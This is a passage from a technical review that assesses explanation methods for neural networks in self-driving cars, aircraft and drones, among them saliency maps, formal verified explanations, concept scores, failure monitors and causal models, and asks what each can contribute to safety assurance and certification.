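For taxiing, Wu and colleagues used a bound of 5%, and their proof holds the pixels of the centre line constant. They suggest that a modest change in brightness, for example from different weather, would leave the estimate acceptable, but the proof does not cover this case because a change in the weather also alters the centre line's pixels. To cover the weather, they would have to let every pixel change. The proof also compares the estimate with the network's earlier estimate, not with the aircraft's true position, so it would hold for an estimate that was wrong by 3 metres.

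The comparison with Anchors has a related weakness. The paper reports 100% robustness for VeriX and 15% for Anchors after 1,000 overlays of traffic signs. VeriX's figure covers tiny changes in brightness, while the overlays replaced whole backgrounds. VeriX's explanations might fail the overlay test too.

### Larger networks and faster proofs

The successor, VeriX+, checks pixels in batches, like a binary search, and uses the bound to choose a better order for checking them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that for a convolutional traffic-sign network, the average explanation shrank from 569 pixels to 356 and the time fell from 32 minutes to about 4.

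Greater speed doesn't remove every limit, as one of their examples shows. For a sign that reads "30 mph", VeriX's explanation was largely scattered around the background, while VeriX+'s concentrated on the number. The researchers say the new explanation makes more sense, but both explanations have the same kind of proof for the same network and image. Preferring the one with the number is a judgement of plausibility, and it doesn't show that the network ignores the background.

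Explanations also tended to be larger when the network was wrong. A simple program that used the explanation's size and the confidence score told correct traffic-sign labels from incorrect ones with 73% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. For a network trained on handwritten digits, size alone distinguished digits from photographs of traffic signs well, and a random photograph had a 98% chance of having a larger explanation than a random digit. But that task is far easier than telling familiar streets from unfamiliar ones. The method also took 42 seconds per image on the digit network, which is too slow for a runtime monitor.

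Later methods aim to reduce the running time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) replaces the network with a much smaller one, built so that a set of pixels sufficient for the small network is provably sufficient for the original. When the verifier ran out of time on a pixel, earlier methods included that pixel in the explanation, so an engineer would see it highlighted although nobody had shown that it mattered. FaVeX, the method in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025), instead sorts pixels into three groups: those it has proved irrelevant, those for which it has found a change of label, and those that remain unknown. For a network with about 230,000 neurons that set negative values to zero, the older kind of explanation covered much of the image, while the pixels with a known change of label formed a small,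 readable pattern.

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) reports formal explanations for five more complex networks in under 70 seconds each. Its guarantee concerns a change to one chosen label, such as from "stop" to "50 mph", which the paper distinguishes from stability under arbitrary noise. These five networks, like FaVeX's large example, classify handwritten digits. Explaining each image requires many proofs, so network size is even more limited than it is for a single proof. These results do not make formal explanations feasible for a detector that works on full camera frames, although they could be practical for a small sign classifier that receives cropped images.

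### Do people find more errors with explanations?

Measuring usefulness requires an experiment with people. In their 2022 study of planted shortcuts, Adebayo and colleagues ran one with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants assessed dog-breed classifiers and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend each for deployment. The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups and warned only one about possible shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV's concept scores or influential training images, except in a control condition, where they saw only the classifier's outputs.

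Without a warning, none of the explanations helped participants detect that a classifier relied on a shortcut. With a warning, there was evidence that the concept scores helped, but only for visible shortcuts. The maps did not help even with a warning. They had picked out visible tags in the automated comparison, but people can't use that information if they don't recognise what it means.

A larger study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), which Adebayo and colleagues summarise, found attribution maps no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. This comparison is more demanding than one with a control group that sees only labels, because similar images are easy to find and understand.

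Neither result settles whether maps help vehicle engineers find faults. Rating a dog classifier is an indirect test of fault-finding, and a specialist with a week to spend may do better than a study participant. A more relevant experiment would give two groups of engineers the same amount of time with the same road classifiers, half of which would contain planted shortcuts. One group would use maps and the other would run extra tests. The researchers would then count the faults each group found and the sound classifiers it wrongly rejected.

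### What a validated explanation must state

To present an explanation as validated, the developers should state:

- The model version, including the exact weights, the number format on the vehicle's computer and the settings of the explanation software. If they retrain the classifier or round its weights, they have to repeat the test.
- The inputs on which they tested the explanation, with the sensor, distances, light and weather, and how they chose the images. A result for clear photographs of whole signs doesn't cover signs behind branches.
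- The property tested, in a form that a test could contradict, along with any mask, baseline or bound.
- The error rate, meaning how often the claim turned out to be false, with the number of independent images and the confidence level. If the claim held every time, they can use the zero-failure bound. For a formal proof, they should report how often the verifier ran out of time.
- The purpose, meaning who will use the explanation and for what decision. If the decision depends on a person reading a map, the evidence should include a test with such people.

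## What explanation-based checks have found

*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) presents NVIDIA's fidelity test for PilotNet, a network that steers a car directly from camera images without labelling anything. The researchers wanted evidence that PilotNet steered by the road and not by something incidental in the picture.

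### Moving the highlighted pixels

PilotNet has five convolutional layers, which respond to features of the image, and three more layers that convert the responses into a steering command. To map the responses onto the image, the researchers averaged them within each convolutional layer. They enlarged the top layer's average to the size of the one below, multiplied the two, and repeated this for each layer down to the image. The maps highlighted lane lines, the lower edges of parked cars and, on a road without markings, the grass at its edge. They did not highlight a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. They also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, although the researchers believed that the training data contained nothing like it.

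These maps do not use the three steering layers. If someone replaced the weights in those layers with random numbers, the car would steer erratically but the maps would not change. So the maps can show where the network responds, but not whether the response affects the steering.

Bojarski and colleagues tested that connection separately. They selected the brightest pixels, widened the selection by 30 pixels, and shifted it sideways while the background stayed in place. Then they shifted only the background, and finally the whole image. Across 200 images, shifting the selected regions changed the median steering command almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the background had a much smaller effect. They report these results as curves, without exact figures.

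The widening makes the test easier to pass. With 30 pixels added on each side, a lane line 3 pixels wide becomes a band 63 pixels wide. The paper does not describe a comparison with an equally large region chosen at random or by an edge detector. An edge detector might have done just as well, since it would also have found the lane lines. Engineers who only wanted to know whether PilotNet used lane lines could have shifted the lines without making a map. The map was more useful for suggesting tests of grass and bushes, which they might not have thought of.

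PilotNet is now mainly of historical interest, but connecting a map to behaviour is still a problem in later studies. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein, 2023) uses perturbation tests to evaluate maps for a detector that combines several cameras. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) presents attention maps for a driving network that look plausible in many ordinary situations but sometimes give little weight to important cues, such as when a driver should look both ways before turning right. The network may not have used the cross traffic in planning its path, or the map may have failed to show that it did. Removing the cross traffic and checking whether the planned path changes would help to distinguish these explanations.

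### Removing objects from the scene

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, tested Alpamayo 1, one of NVIDIA's vision-language-action models, by removing one object at a time from 210 street scenes from Boston and Singapore. This gave 3,062 edited images. One program found the objects, another traced their outlines, and an image generator filled each gap with plausible background to avoid the grey rectangles of a simple deletion test.

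The model predicts several possible trajectories for each image. The researchers averaged them and measured the mean distance between the average path before and after the removal:

$$\text{AD} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\bar p_t^{\,\text{edited}} - \bar p_t^{\,\text{original}}\big\|,$$

where $\bar p_t$ is the position at step $t$.

| Removed object | Number | Mean shift of the path | How often it shifted the path most in its scene |
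|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m | 19.1% |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m | 16.4% |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m | 7.7% |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m | 7.9% |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m | 5.0% |

The average effects are mostly what a driver would expect. Traffic lights affect the path more than their size suggests. Among the 119 lights whose colour the software could identify, removing a red light shifted the path by an average of 0.76 metres, and removing a green one shifted it by 0.23 metres. Individual results are much stranger. In one scene a tennis racket had the largest effect of any object, and in another a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one who was stepping into the car's path.

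Removing an object brought the model's best trajectory closer to the human driver's in 49.3% of cases. Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that the model responds to the scene as a whole instead of tracking the most safety-critical object. But the model samples its trajectories at random, so chance alone would produce a similar figure.

The rankings are also very noisy. Over three runs with different random seeds, an object's rank varied by 4.7 places on average, compared with about seven for completely random ranks in a scene of about 14 objects. The rankings therefore carry some information, but not enough to say which object mattered most in a particular scene. A useful control would be to run the model twice on the unaltered image and disregard any removal that shifts the path no further than the second run does. Another would be to repaint an equally large patch of empty road, since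 larger objects tended to shift the path more and the repainting could cause part of that effect.

The researchers also gave the model unusual input, a single still image from the front camera with all the other cameras blanked out. Its responses may differ when it receives the full set of cameras.

The paper also looks inside the network. Removing a bus should make the word "bus" less likely in the language part's internal values, but the difference was only about 1 in 100,000, and for buses the probability rose slightly. In about 17% of removals, the final internal value passed to the trajectory network changed by less than the median, while the accuracy of the trajectory changed by more than the median. The paper calls these cases "silent" and suggests that the removed object influences the trajectory by another route. But if the two measures were unrelated, 25% of removals would fall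 into this group. The 17% figure shows that the internal value is a poor guide to the model's behaviour, but it is weak evidence for a separate route.

Object removal needs no attribution map, and it works on a network that outputs no labels. For safety purposes, engineers can test whether the car responds to a particular object, which is a narrower question than which object matters most. For example, they can paint out a pedestrian who steps into the road and check whether the car still brakes. If it brakes just as hard, it may not have been braking for the pedestrian. The scene must contain no other reason to stop, because a red light, for instance, would keep the car braking whether or not the model had detected the pedestrian.

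### Grouping errors by their cause

Removing objects one by one explains a single decision, but a developer with thousands of misclassified images needs to know which of them share a cause. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, built a tool for this called HUDD. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the network's output score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below according to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer. HUDD works as follows:

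1. It computes a heatmap of the neurons in each layer for every misclassified test image.
2. It measures the distance between each pair of heatmaps, groups images with similar ones, and keeps the layer with the most compact groups.
3. Engineers look at a few images from each group and try to identify a common cause.
4. HUDD selects new, unlabelled images whose heatmaps resemble those in the groups. Engineers label these images and retrain the network with them.

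HUDD was tested on six networks. Only the traffic-sign classifier processes images of the road scene. The other five detect a driver's gaze direction, whether the eyes are open, head position, the location of facial features, and whether a person wears glasses. HUDD sorted 2,317 misclassified traffic-sign images into 20 groups, so an engineer who checks five images per group needs to view only 100.

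The researchers tested whether the groups corresponded to real causes by using simulated faces, for which they knew the head angle, eyelid opening and other parameters. They listed in advance the values likely to cause errors. A group counted as explained if one of these parameters varied at most half as much within the group as among all the errors, and its average in the group was close to one of the listed values. This was true of 13 of 15 groups for gaze, 8 of 14 for open eyes and 15 of 17 for head position. The traffic-sign photographs had no such parameters, so this evidence doesn't extend to the one network that processes images of the road.

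One group contained eyes looking straight ahead. The gaze network had labels for eight directions but none for the middle, so it could not have given a correct answer. Plotting the errors against the gaze angle would also have revealed this gap in the specification. Two head-position groups showed faces with visible white teeth, which were absent from the training images. No simulator parameter recorded teeth, so a table of errors by parameter would have missed this, although someone browsing the misclassified faces might have noticed it.

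Retraining allows a direct comparison with a simpler method. The researchers repeated the procedure ten times with the same number of newly labelled images, but chose them at random:

| Network | Accuracy before | With HUDD's choice | With a random choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% | 0.30 points |
| Gaze | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% | 0.43 points |
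| Open eyes | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% | 2.08 points |
| Head position | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.30% | 1.83 points |
| Facial features | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% | 1.40 points |
| Glasses | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% | 0.37 points |

For traffic signs, random selection achieved 97% of HUDD's improvement. HUDD's advantage of 0.30 points amounts to about 38 of the 12,631 test images. This figure may overstate the advantage, because HUDD used errors on the test images to choose the new images, and the researchers then measured accuracy on the same test set. A separate test set would show whether the advantage is real.

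Fahmy and colleagues did not test whether the heatmaps faithfully show what the network relied on. In some layers, their method counts only positive weights. Guided backpropagation also discards negative signals, and it failed the original weight-randomisation test, so the same test would be worth running on their method. Unfaithful heatmaps could still sort images into useful groups, but engineers should not cite them as evidence of what the network relied on.

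The same group later developed a version without heatmaps. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) clusters features extracted from the images instead and uses HUDD as the baseline. It points out that companies often buy finished networks that they cannot modify, which rules out HUDD's heatmaps, and that comparing heatmaps is computationally demanding for large layers. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) includes heatmaps as one of several sources of features. A developer could reasonably start by clustering the images themselves and turn to heatmaps only if the groups make no sense.

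### Warning before a failure

HUDD works on errors after they have happened, whereas *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) used attention maps to predict failures while a simulated car was driving. The car was controlled by DAVE-2, an earlier name for PilotNet's design, and a failure meant leaving the road. ThirdEye computes a SmoothGrad map for each camera image and reduces it to a single number, such as the map's average brightness or how much it has changed since the previous frame. It raises an alarm if the highest number within one second exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold for an expected false-alarm rate of 5% of one-second windows during normal driving.

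They recorded 349 failures over 71 laps. Bad weather and darkness caused about a third. The rest came from networks with deliberate faults, such as wrong labels in the training data. For comparison they used SelfOracle, an autoencoder that checks whether the camera image is unfamiliar and uses no explanation. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and the ThirdEye figures are for the setting based on changes between frames:

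| Cause of failure | ThirdEye: failures detected | ThirdEye: precision | SelfOracle: failures detected | SelfOracle: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather or darkness | 100% | 30% | 87% | 23% |
| Milder weather | 96% | 34% | 98% | 23% |
| Faulty networks | 100% | 69% | 74% | 48% |
| Average | 99% | 44% | 86% | 31% |

ThirdEye's clearest advantage is with faulty networks, where the images look normal and an image monitor has little to detect. In milder weather, SelfOracle detected slightly more failures than ThirdEye.

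On average, more than half of ThirdEye's alarms were still false. A false alarm in 5% of one-second windows means 180 an hour, far too many for a car that stops at each one. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), the original evaluation of SelfOracle, reported that it predicted 77% of failures up to six seconds ahead, with a 1% false-alarm rate in normal driving. The two papers used different thresholds and different sets of failures, so the 77% and the 99% are not directly comparable.

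The researchers motivate ThirdEye with a picture in which the network's attention drifts from the road to the background shortly before a failure. But the setting in the table does not use the location of the attention. As the paper defines it, the score for $n$ pixels with map values $h_i$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_{t,i} - h_{t-1,i}\big) = \bar h_t - \bar h_{t-1},$$

which is simply the change in the map's average brightness. Moving all the attention from the road to the trees would leave this score at zero if the average stayed the same. ThirdEye's success therefore doesn't show that the network fails because it looks in the wrong place. Another setting, which does use location, detected 96% of failures with the same precision of 44%.

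Stocco and colleagues did not test whether the maps were faithful to the network. A monitor can work without faithful maps if its score rises before failures, but its users then have no grounds to treat the map as the reason for an alarm.

A later comparison favours monitors that do not use explanations. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) tested ensembles and a related method that randomly switches off neurons, in the same simulator and on more than 250 failures. These monitors detected 6% to 15% more failures than SelfOracle and ThirdEye. ThirdEye detected 99% of failures at the setting in the table, which leaves too little room for that improvement, so the later study must have used other settings or failures. Ensembles need a lot of computation, but so does ThirdEye, which computes gradients for 20 noisy copies of every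 image.

Explanations did better against a different baseline, the camera image. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), a preliminary study, trained a second network to predict PilotNet's steering error from either the camera image or PilotNet's saliency map. The network predicted failures better from the maps, which evidently contained information about PilotNet that was hard to extract from the image alone. The study did not compare the maps with the disagreement of an ensemble, which is also information about the model.

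Monitors that read a network's internal values raise the same question. Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, compared such monitors with ones that use only observable data. The score below is the probability that the monitor ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Task | With internal values | Without internal values |
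|---|---|---|
| Drawing a map of the lanes | 0.780 | 0.825 |
| Planning a path | 0.868 | 0.924 |

For path planning, the better monitor used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned trajectory. These internal values are not explanations, but Advani's comparison would work just as well for an explanation-based monitor. If a developer claims attention maps improve safety, the baseline for testing that claim should include the network's outputs as well as its input images.

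Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor from readable rules about how operating conditions affect a perception component. The rules are both the monitor and its explanation, so there is no separate map that might misrepresent what the monitor does. On their driving data, the monitor improved safety more than other recent monitors while keeping the vehicle available for its task. They also used it to identify conditions in which the component is reliable, which could help a developer set the limits of the operating domain. A developer can test such a rule by counting the component's errors in the conditions the rule covers, such as heavy rain.

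### Looking for shortcuts

A classifier that relies on crosswalk stripes to recognize pedestrians can misclassify someone on a plain stretch of road with high confidence, so a monitor may never raise an alarm. Concept scores such as TCAV's are meant to find this kind of shortcut.

Suppose engineers audit a pedestrian classifier and get a TCAV score of 0.9 for "crosswalk stripes". The score measures how often stripes push the classifier towards "pedestrian" but not how strongly, so the effect could be too small to change any label. If the engineers instead paint out the stripes in 1,000 images and the number of missed people rises from 10 to 80, they can compare the 70 additional misses per 1,000 images with the safety requirement.

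Concept scoring takes less work than editing images when there are many candidates. Once the engineers have collected example pictures, they can score fifty concepts without editing any street scenes, then paint out only the few that score highest. Concept scores might also help with conditions that are hard to edit, such as a wet road. But Adebayo and colleagues found no benefit from concept scores for shortcuts that people could not easily see, so a low score for "wet" would be poor evidence that wetness doesn't affect the classifier. Engineers would do better to photograph the same streets wet and dry and compare how often the classifier misses something.

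### Aircraft and drones

In aviation, the runtime guard for TaxiNet rejects images using neuron rules that can also serve as explanations. These rules raised heading accuracy from 70.0% to 76.0%. A simpler guard would reject dark images. Going by the accuracies that Watson and colleagues measured in bright and dark images, rejecting the same number of images at random from the dark ones would have raised accuracy to about 73.5%, if both studies used the same mix of images. Rejecting the darkest images first might do as well as the neuron rules.

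Daedalean's aircraft detector labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. The developers saw this error in the output before they had any explanation for it, then traced the probable cause to training images of a helicopter with a cone-shaped mast. An attribution map highlighting the cone would have added little, because the detector's box already contained the cone.

Explanation-based checks are difficult for a different reason when a classifier chooses landing sites for a drone. Grad-CAM maps are so coarse that a single bright square could contain a distant child, the child's shadow and grass. The map could not then show which of them led the classifier to reject the site.

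Engineers can edit the image to test whether the classifier is responding to the child or the shadow. They remove only the child from one copy and only the shadow from another. If the classifier rejects the site only when the shadow is present, it may accept a lawn with a child on it under an overcast sky. Engineers can confirm this by flying the drone over a child-sized dummy on a cloudy day.

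## Whether explanations can meet assurance requirements

A reviewer who knows what a classifier relies on can judge whether its good test results are likely to continue on other streets. That is the main reason for putting explanations into an assurance case. As an argument with premises, it runs:

1. A classifier that relies on shortcuts may fail in conditions that the tests did not cover.
2. Explanations show what the classifier relies on.
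3. Reviewers can tell whether that reliance is appropriate.
4. What reviewers find in the explained images holds across the operating domain.

If all four are true, explanations reduce the doubt that testing leaves. Each of them faces a serious objection.

### Would wider tests find the same failures?

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the correlations behind shortcuts to two sources. Some exist in the world, such as those between waterbirds and water or between pedestrians and crosswalks. Others come from how people collected the images, such as a signature that appears mostly on pictures of one kind of bird. A classifier that relies on the signature fails as soon as new images lack it, but one that relies on crosswalks can work for years and fail only for the minority of pedestrians who cross elsewhere, which barely lowers its average accuracy.

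*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that explanation-based audits have repeatedly found hidden faults in otherwise accurate models. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a case in which researchers used heatmaps to examine a model meant to detect lung disease and found that it had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient before taking the X-ray.

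An explanation can be useful as a source of ideas for tests, even if it adds nothing once someone has run them. A sceptic can answer that wider testing would reveal the same faults, and would measure them in missed pedestrians instead of coloured pixels. An engineer who photographs enough people away from crosswalks can find out without an explanation that the classifier misses them. But somebody has to think of the condition first, and few people would have planned a test with the metal tokens removed. *The Pragmatic Frames* also notes that researchers typically investigate spurious correlations only when their test set happens to capture the resulting failures.

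### Do maps show reliance, or only what stands out?

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution maps reflect what a network has learned. They trained networks on three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark helped to predict the label. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it didn't help to predict the label. The third had no watermarks.

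The researchers then computed maps with five popular methods and measured the importance each map gave to the watermark's area relative to the average for the whole image. Adding a watermark to a test picture substantially raised the importance of that area for every network, including those that had never seen one in training. If the maps showed what a network relies on, the watermark should have mattered far more to the networks that had learned to use it. The watermark's presence explained more than 45% of the variation in importance, while its usefulness for predicting the label in training explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector.

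Crosswalk stripes are bright and have sharp edges, so a map may well highlight them even if the pedestrian classifier ignores them.

Even a faithful map can mislead a reviewer, because a network may use a feature to correct for its effect. For example, a classifier might use the outline of a raindrop on the lens to work out what is behind it. The map would show that the raindrop affects the output, and a reviewer could mistake this for a fault.

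If explanations contain information about unknown shortcuts, as *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* finds, a program might extract it even where a person cannot. Clark and colleagues discarded the sign of each pixel's contribution, so their measure could not distinguish a watermark that pushed the network towards "dog" from one that pushed it towards "cat". Maps that keep the sign, computed for the label that the shortcut favours, might do better.

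The most convincing reply is to test the networks on altered images instead of relying on explanation maps. When Clark and colleagues used pictures where the watermark no longer predicted the label, only the networks that had learned the shortcut became much less accurate. Changing a suspected feature and measuring the output shows directly whether a network relies on it, so explanations based on such changes are much safer evidence of what the network uses.

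### When context is legitimate evidence

Even when an explanation correctly shows that a classifier uses crosswalk stripes to recognize pedestrians, reviewers may disagree about whether this is a fault. People also expect pedestrians at crosswalks, and *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) points out that people use context to become more confident. *The Pragmatic Frames* finds that researchers differ considerably in when and why they consider a correlation worrying. Adebayo and colleagues say that the decision ultimately takes expertise in the subject.

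*Spurious Features Everywhere* offers a criterion that reviewers can check. A feature is harmful if it is enough to trigger the label when the object is absent, as when a classifier sees a bird feeder and reports a hummingbird. Three invented pedestrian classifiers show what this criterion catches. Each reports a pedestrian if the score is at least 0.5:

| Classifier | Person without stripes | Stripes without a person | Both | What happens on the road |
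|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.95 | Finds people everywhere |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.95 | Reports people on empty crosswalks |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.95 | Misses people away from crosswalks |

All three classifiers use the stripes, and a faithful explanation of a photograph containing both a person and stripes would show this. The criterion identifies B's fault but passes C, which is probably the most dangerous. Reviewers therefore also need the converse test, removing the context and checking that the classifier still finds the person. A passes both tests, so its use of context is legitimate. Retraining A to ignore stripes could do harm if it then missed more of the partly hidden people at crosswalks.

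With these two tests, reviewers no longer have to judge whether a feature looks appropriate. But the tests measure errors, so the explanation has again been useful mainly for choosing what to test.

### From a sample of images to the operating domain

Conventional software testing assumes that a result for a few well-chosen inputs holds for a whole group of similar inputs. One expert interviewed by Fresz and colleagues called this the "uniformity hypothesis". If a speed limiter cuts the throttle at 131 and 140 km/h, it will almost certainly do so at 135. For a neural network, nobody knows in advance which images belong to the same group, so a hundred reassuring explanations for images of pedestrians in summer may not apply to pedestrians in winter coats.

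Engineers can limit how often a classifier might rely on a feature, such as stripes, by checking explanations for images drawn at random from the operating domain. If none of 300 explanations shows reliance on stripes, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that the classifier relies on them in fewer than 1% of images. This holds only if the check never misses a case. If it detects only 60% of cases, the bound rises to about 1.7%. If it consistently misses one type of reliance, such as reliance on a blurred background, the sample sets no limit on how often that type occurs.

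Random sampling also requires the engineers to know how often each condition occurs, and the same requirement weakens ordinary tests. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) calls the inference from such evidence to the system's actual performance a "leap of faith" that developers should make as small as possible. Explanations can reduce this uncertainty when they reveal a condition that the sample left out, but a sample of explanations has the same gaps as the images they explain.

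### The NVIDIA criteria

A true explanation can also be the wrong kind for the decision being made. In June 2026, Priyadershi and colleagues, all at NVIDIA, published 19 criteria for matching explanation methods to the evidence that safety work needs. They derived the criteria from AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262, and divided them among seven stages of a system's life.

One clause of ISO/PAS 8800, for example, describes how a triggering condition activates a fault or an insufficiency, which results in an error. The researchers used this clause to derive the criterion that an explanation must contain a directed path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. They scored six methods by the type of output they produce, regardless of its quality. A structural causal model meets the criterion because it consists of arrows, a counterfactual partly meets it because it shows one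 path at a time, and SHAP fails because it produces a ranked list with no arrows.

A method gets two points for each criterion it satisfies and one for each it partly satisfies, so the maximum is 38:

| Method | Satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
| Causal tracing (following an effect back to its source) | 9 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
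| Counterfactuals | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Written reasoning traces | 3 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 | 7 |

For each stage, the researchers compared the better of the two causal methods with the best of the other four. With $n$ criteria in the stage, the lead is

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{best causal score} - \text{best other score}}{2n}.$$

The four criteria for hazard identification are the directed path, the size of the effect, control of confounding factors, and a list of triggering conditions. The causal model scores 8 and the best alternative, counterfactuals, scores 3. The difference of 5 points is 62.5% of the causal model's score.

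| Stage | Criteria | Lead of the causal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 4 | 62.5% |
| Safety requirements | 2 | None (tie) |
| Data management | 3 | 50% |
| Model development | 1 | None (reasoning traces score higher) |
| Verification | 2 | None (tie) |
| Runtime monitoring | 3 | None (tie) |
| Incident investigation | 4 | 50% |

Priyadershi and colleagues call causal methods necessary at stages where the lead is at least 30%, and three stages meet that threshold. The same three would meet any threshold up to 50%, and they would still meet the 30% threshold if any single score dropped by one step.

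This robustness applies only to the arithmetic. The researchers wrote the criteria and did the scoring themselves, and nobody outside the company has repeated the scoring yet. Five of the 19 criteria formalise demands that the clauses imply but don't state. The researchers acknowledge both limits. They plan to bring in two or three external raters and have promised to downgrade any verdict that the raters contest. A causal model would also get full marks for having arrows even if every arrow were wrong, so a high score doesn't mean that the explanation is true.

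### What the causal model found in 1,996 clips

The pilot tested three of the six methods on one of NVIDIA's driving models. The researchers applied seven kinds of disturbance at several strengths to 1,996 driving clips, which gave 79,840 records, and repeated the analysis on ten random divisions of the data. The causal model connected only three of the seven disturbances to the planned trajectory, and these were the same three in all ten divisions. The researchers attribute the missing connections to the statistical test, which performed poorly with weaker effects and sparse data.

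Diagnosis was less successful. A program that tried to identify the root cause from signals further down the chain was right 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% it would have scored by always choosing the most common cause.

SHAP, which scored 14 points, was of some practical use. It ranked the active disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of the silent failures the researchers examined, in which the trajectory moved by more than a metre but the written trace stayed the same. But the statistical model that SHAP was explaining accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the trajectory's deviation, so even a faithful ranking would leave most of that variation unexplained.

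The simplest method, comparing each disturbed clip with its original, did best and revealed all seven effects. Priyadershi and colleagues classify this comparison as correlational and suggest it for screening, which seems too modest. They had applied the disturbances themselves, so the comparison was an experiment, and it measures $E[Y \mid do(X = x)]$, the effect of an intervention, without a causal graph. It shows that fog moves the trajectory and by how much, but not the path by which it does so. The criteria have no column for this method.

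### What "causal" means in the standards

The conclusion that causal methods are necessary depends on what "causal" means. Priyadershi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's sense of the word. His hierarchy separates association (how cars brake at overgrown signs), intervention (how they would brake if someone covered a sign) and counterfactuals (whether this car would have stopped if its sign had been clear). The researchers acknowledge that engineers also use "causal" to describe a well-reasoned account of how something went wrong, and that other readings would favour particular methods less.

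Safety engineers have long used "causal" in that broader sense. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) describes hazard analysis as causal reasoning, either forwards from causes to effects or backwards from effects to causes. One of its examples is the fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and branches into the combinations of causes that could produce it. The NTSB's account of the Tempe crash is also causal in this sense. When the label changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions and predicted that she would stay still, and the car didn't brake. Investigators traced this path from a condition to a hazard without fitting a causal model.

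In Burton's similar model of machine-learning failures, poor training data leave an insufficiency in the classifier, a particular input exposes it, the output is wrong, later processing fails to correct the error, and the vehicle does something unsafe. He proposed that ISO/PAS 8800, then in preparation, should refer to such a model, and the clause that Priyadershi and colleagues quote describes nearly the same sequence. Burton expects engineers to establish the links between these steps through judgement as well as measured correlations.

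His proposal doesn't settle what the published document means. Priyadershi and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 lists causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis among its techniques, but the listed techniques are optional. A fault tree would probably satisfy the same clauses as a structural causal model if engineers had tested its links by experiment, for example by adding fog or painting out stripes. On either reading, a heatmap or a ranked list cannot satisfy those clauses by itself, because it doesn't describe how a condition leads to a hazard.

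Burton writes that heatmaps can increase confidence in other analyses, for instance by helping engineers work out why the classifier failed on certain inputs, although they may not measure any property that leads to errors.

### What fifteen experts expected

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on AI certification and explanation methods between January and March 2024. The researchers conclude that explanations can help developers find errors and biases but will have limited impact on certification. Several interviewees had seen explanations work in development. One described a project in which explanations revealed errors in an image application, and another had found bias in a text application. Failures were also common, often because the explanations were too complicated for their intended users. Almost all the interviewees doubted that anyone can truly measure explainability.

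The individual answers are more mixed than the summary. Eight of the 15 interviewees expected a medium impact on certification, three low to medium, three low, and one medium to high. All five who actively research explanation methods expected at least a medium impact, compared with four of the other ten. The researchers may know more about what the methods can do, or they may be attached to their own field. The sample of 15 people, drawn from the interviewers' own networks, is too small to tell. The interviews took place before ISO/PAS 8800 was published.

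Two interviewees said that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard but assume that the evidence is correct. However useful explanations become, a manufacturer can still submit a false one in good faith because the software that produced it was wrong. Somebody then has to check how the explanation was produced, which takes expertise that certifiers may not have. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) had said that explanations could give an authority confidence, but that there were no concrete methods for showing that an explanation was correct. Formal methods such as VeriX have since provided some for small networks.

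### What a pass and an alarm are worth

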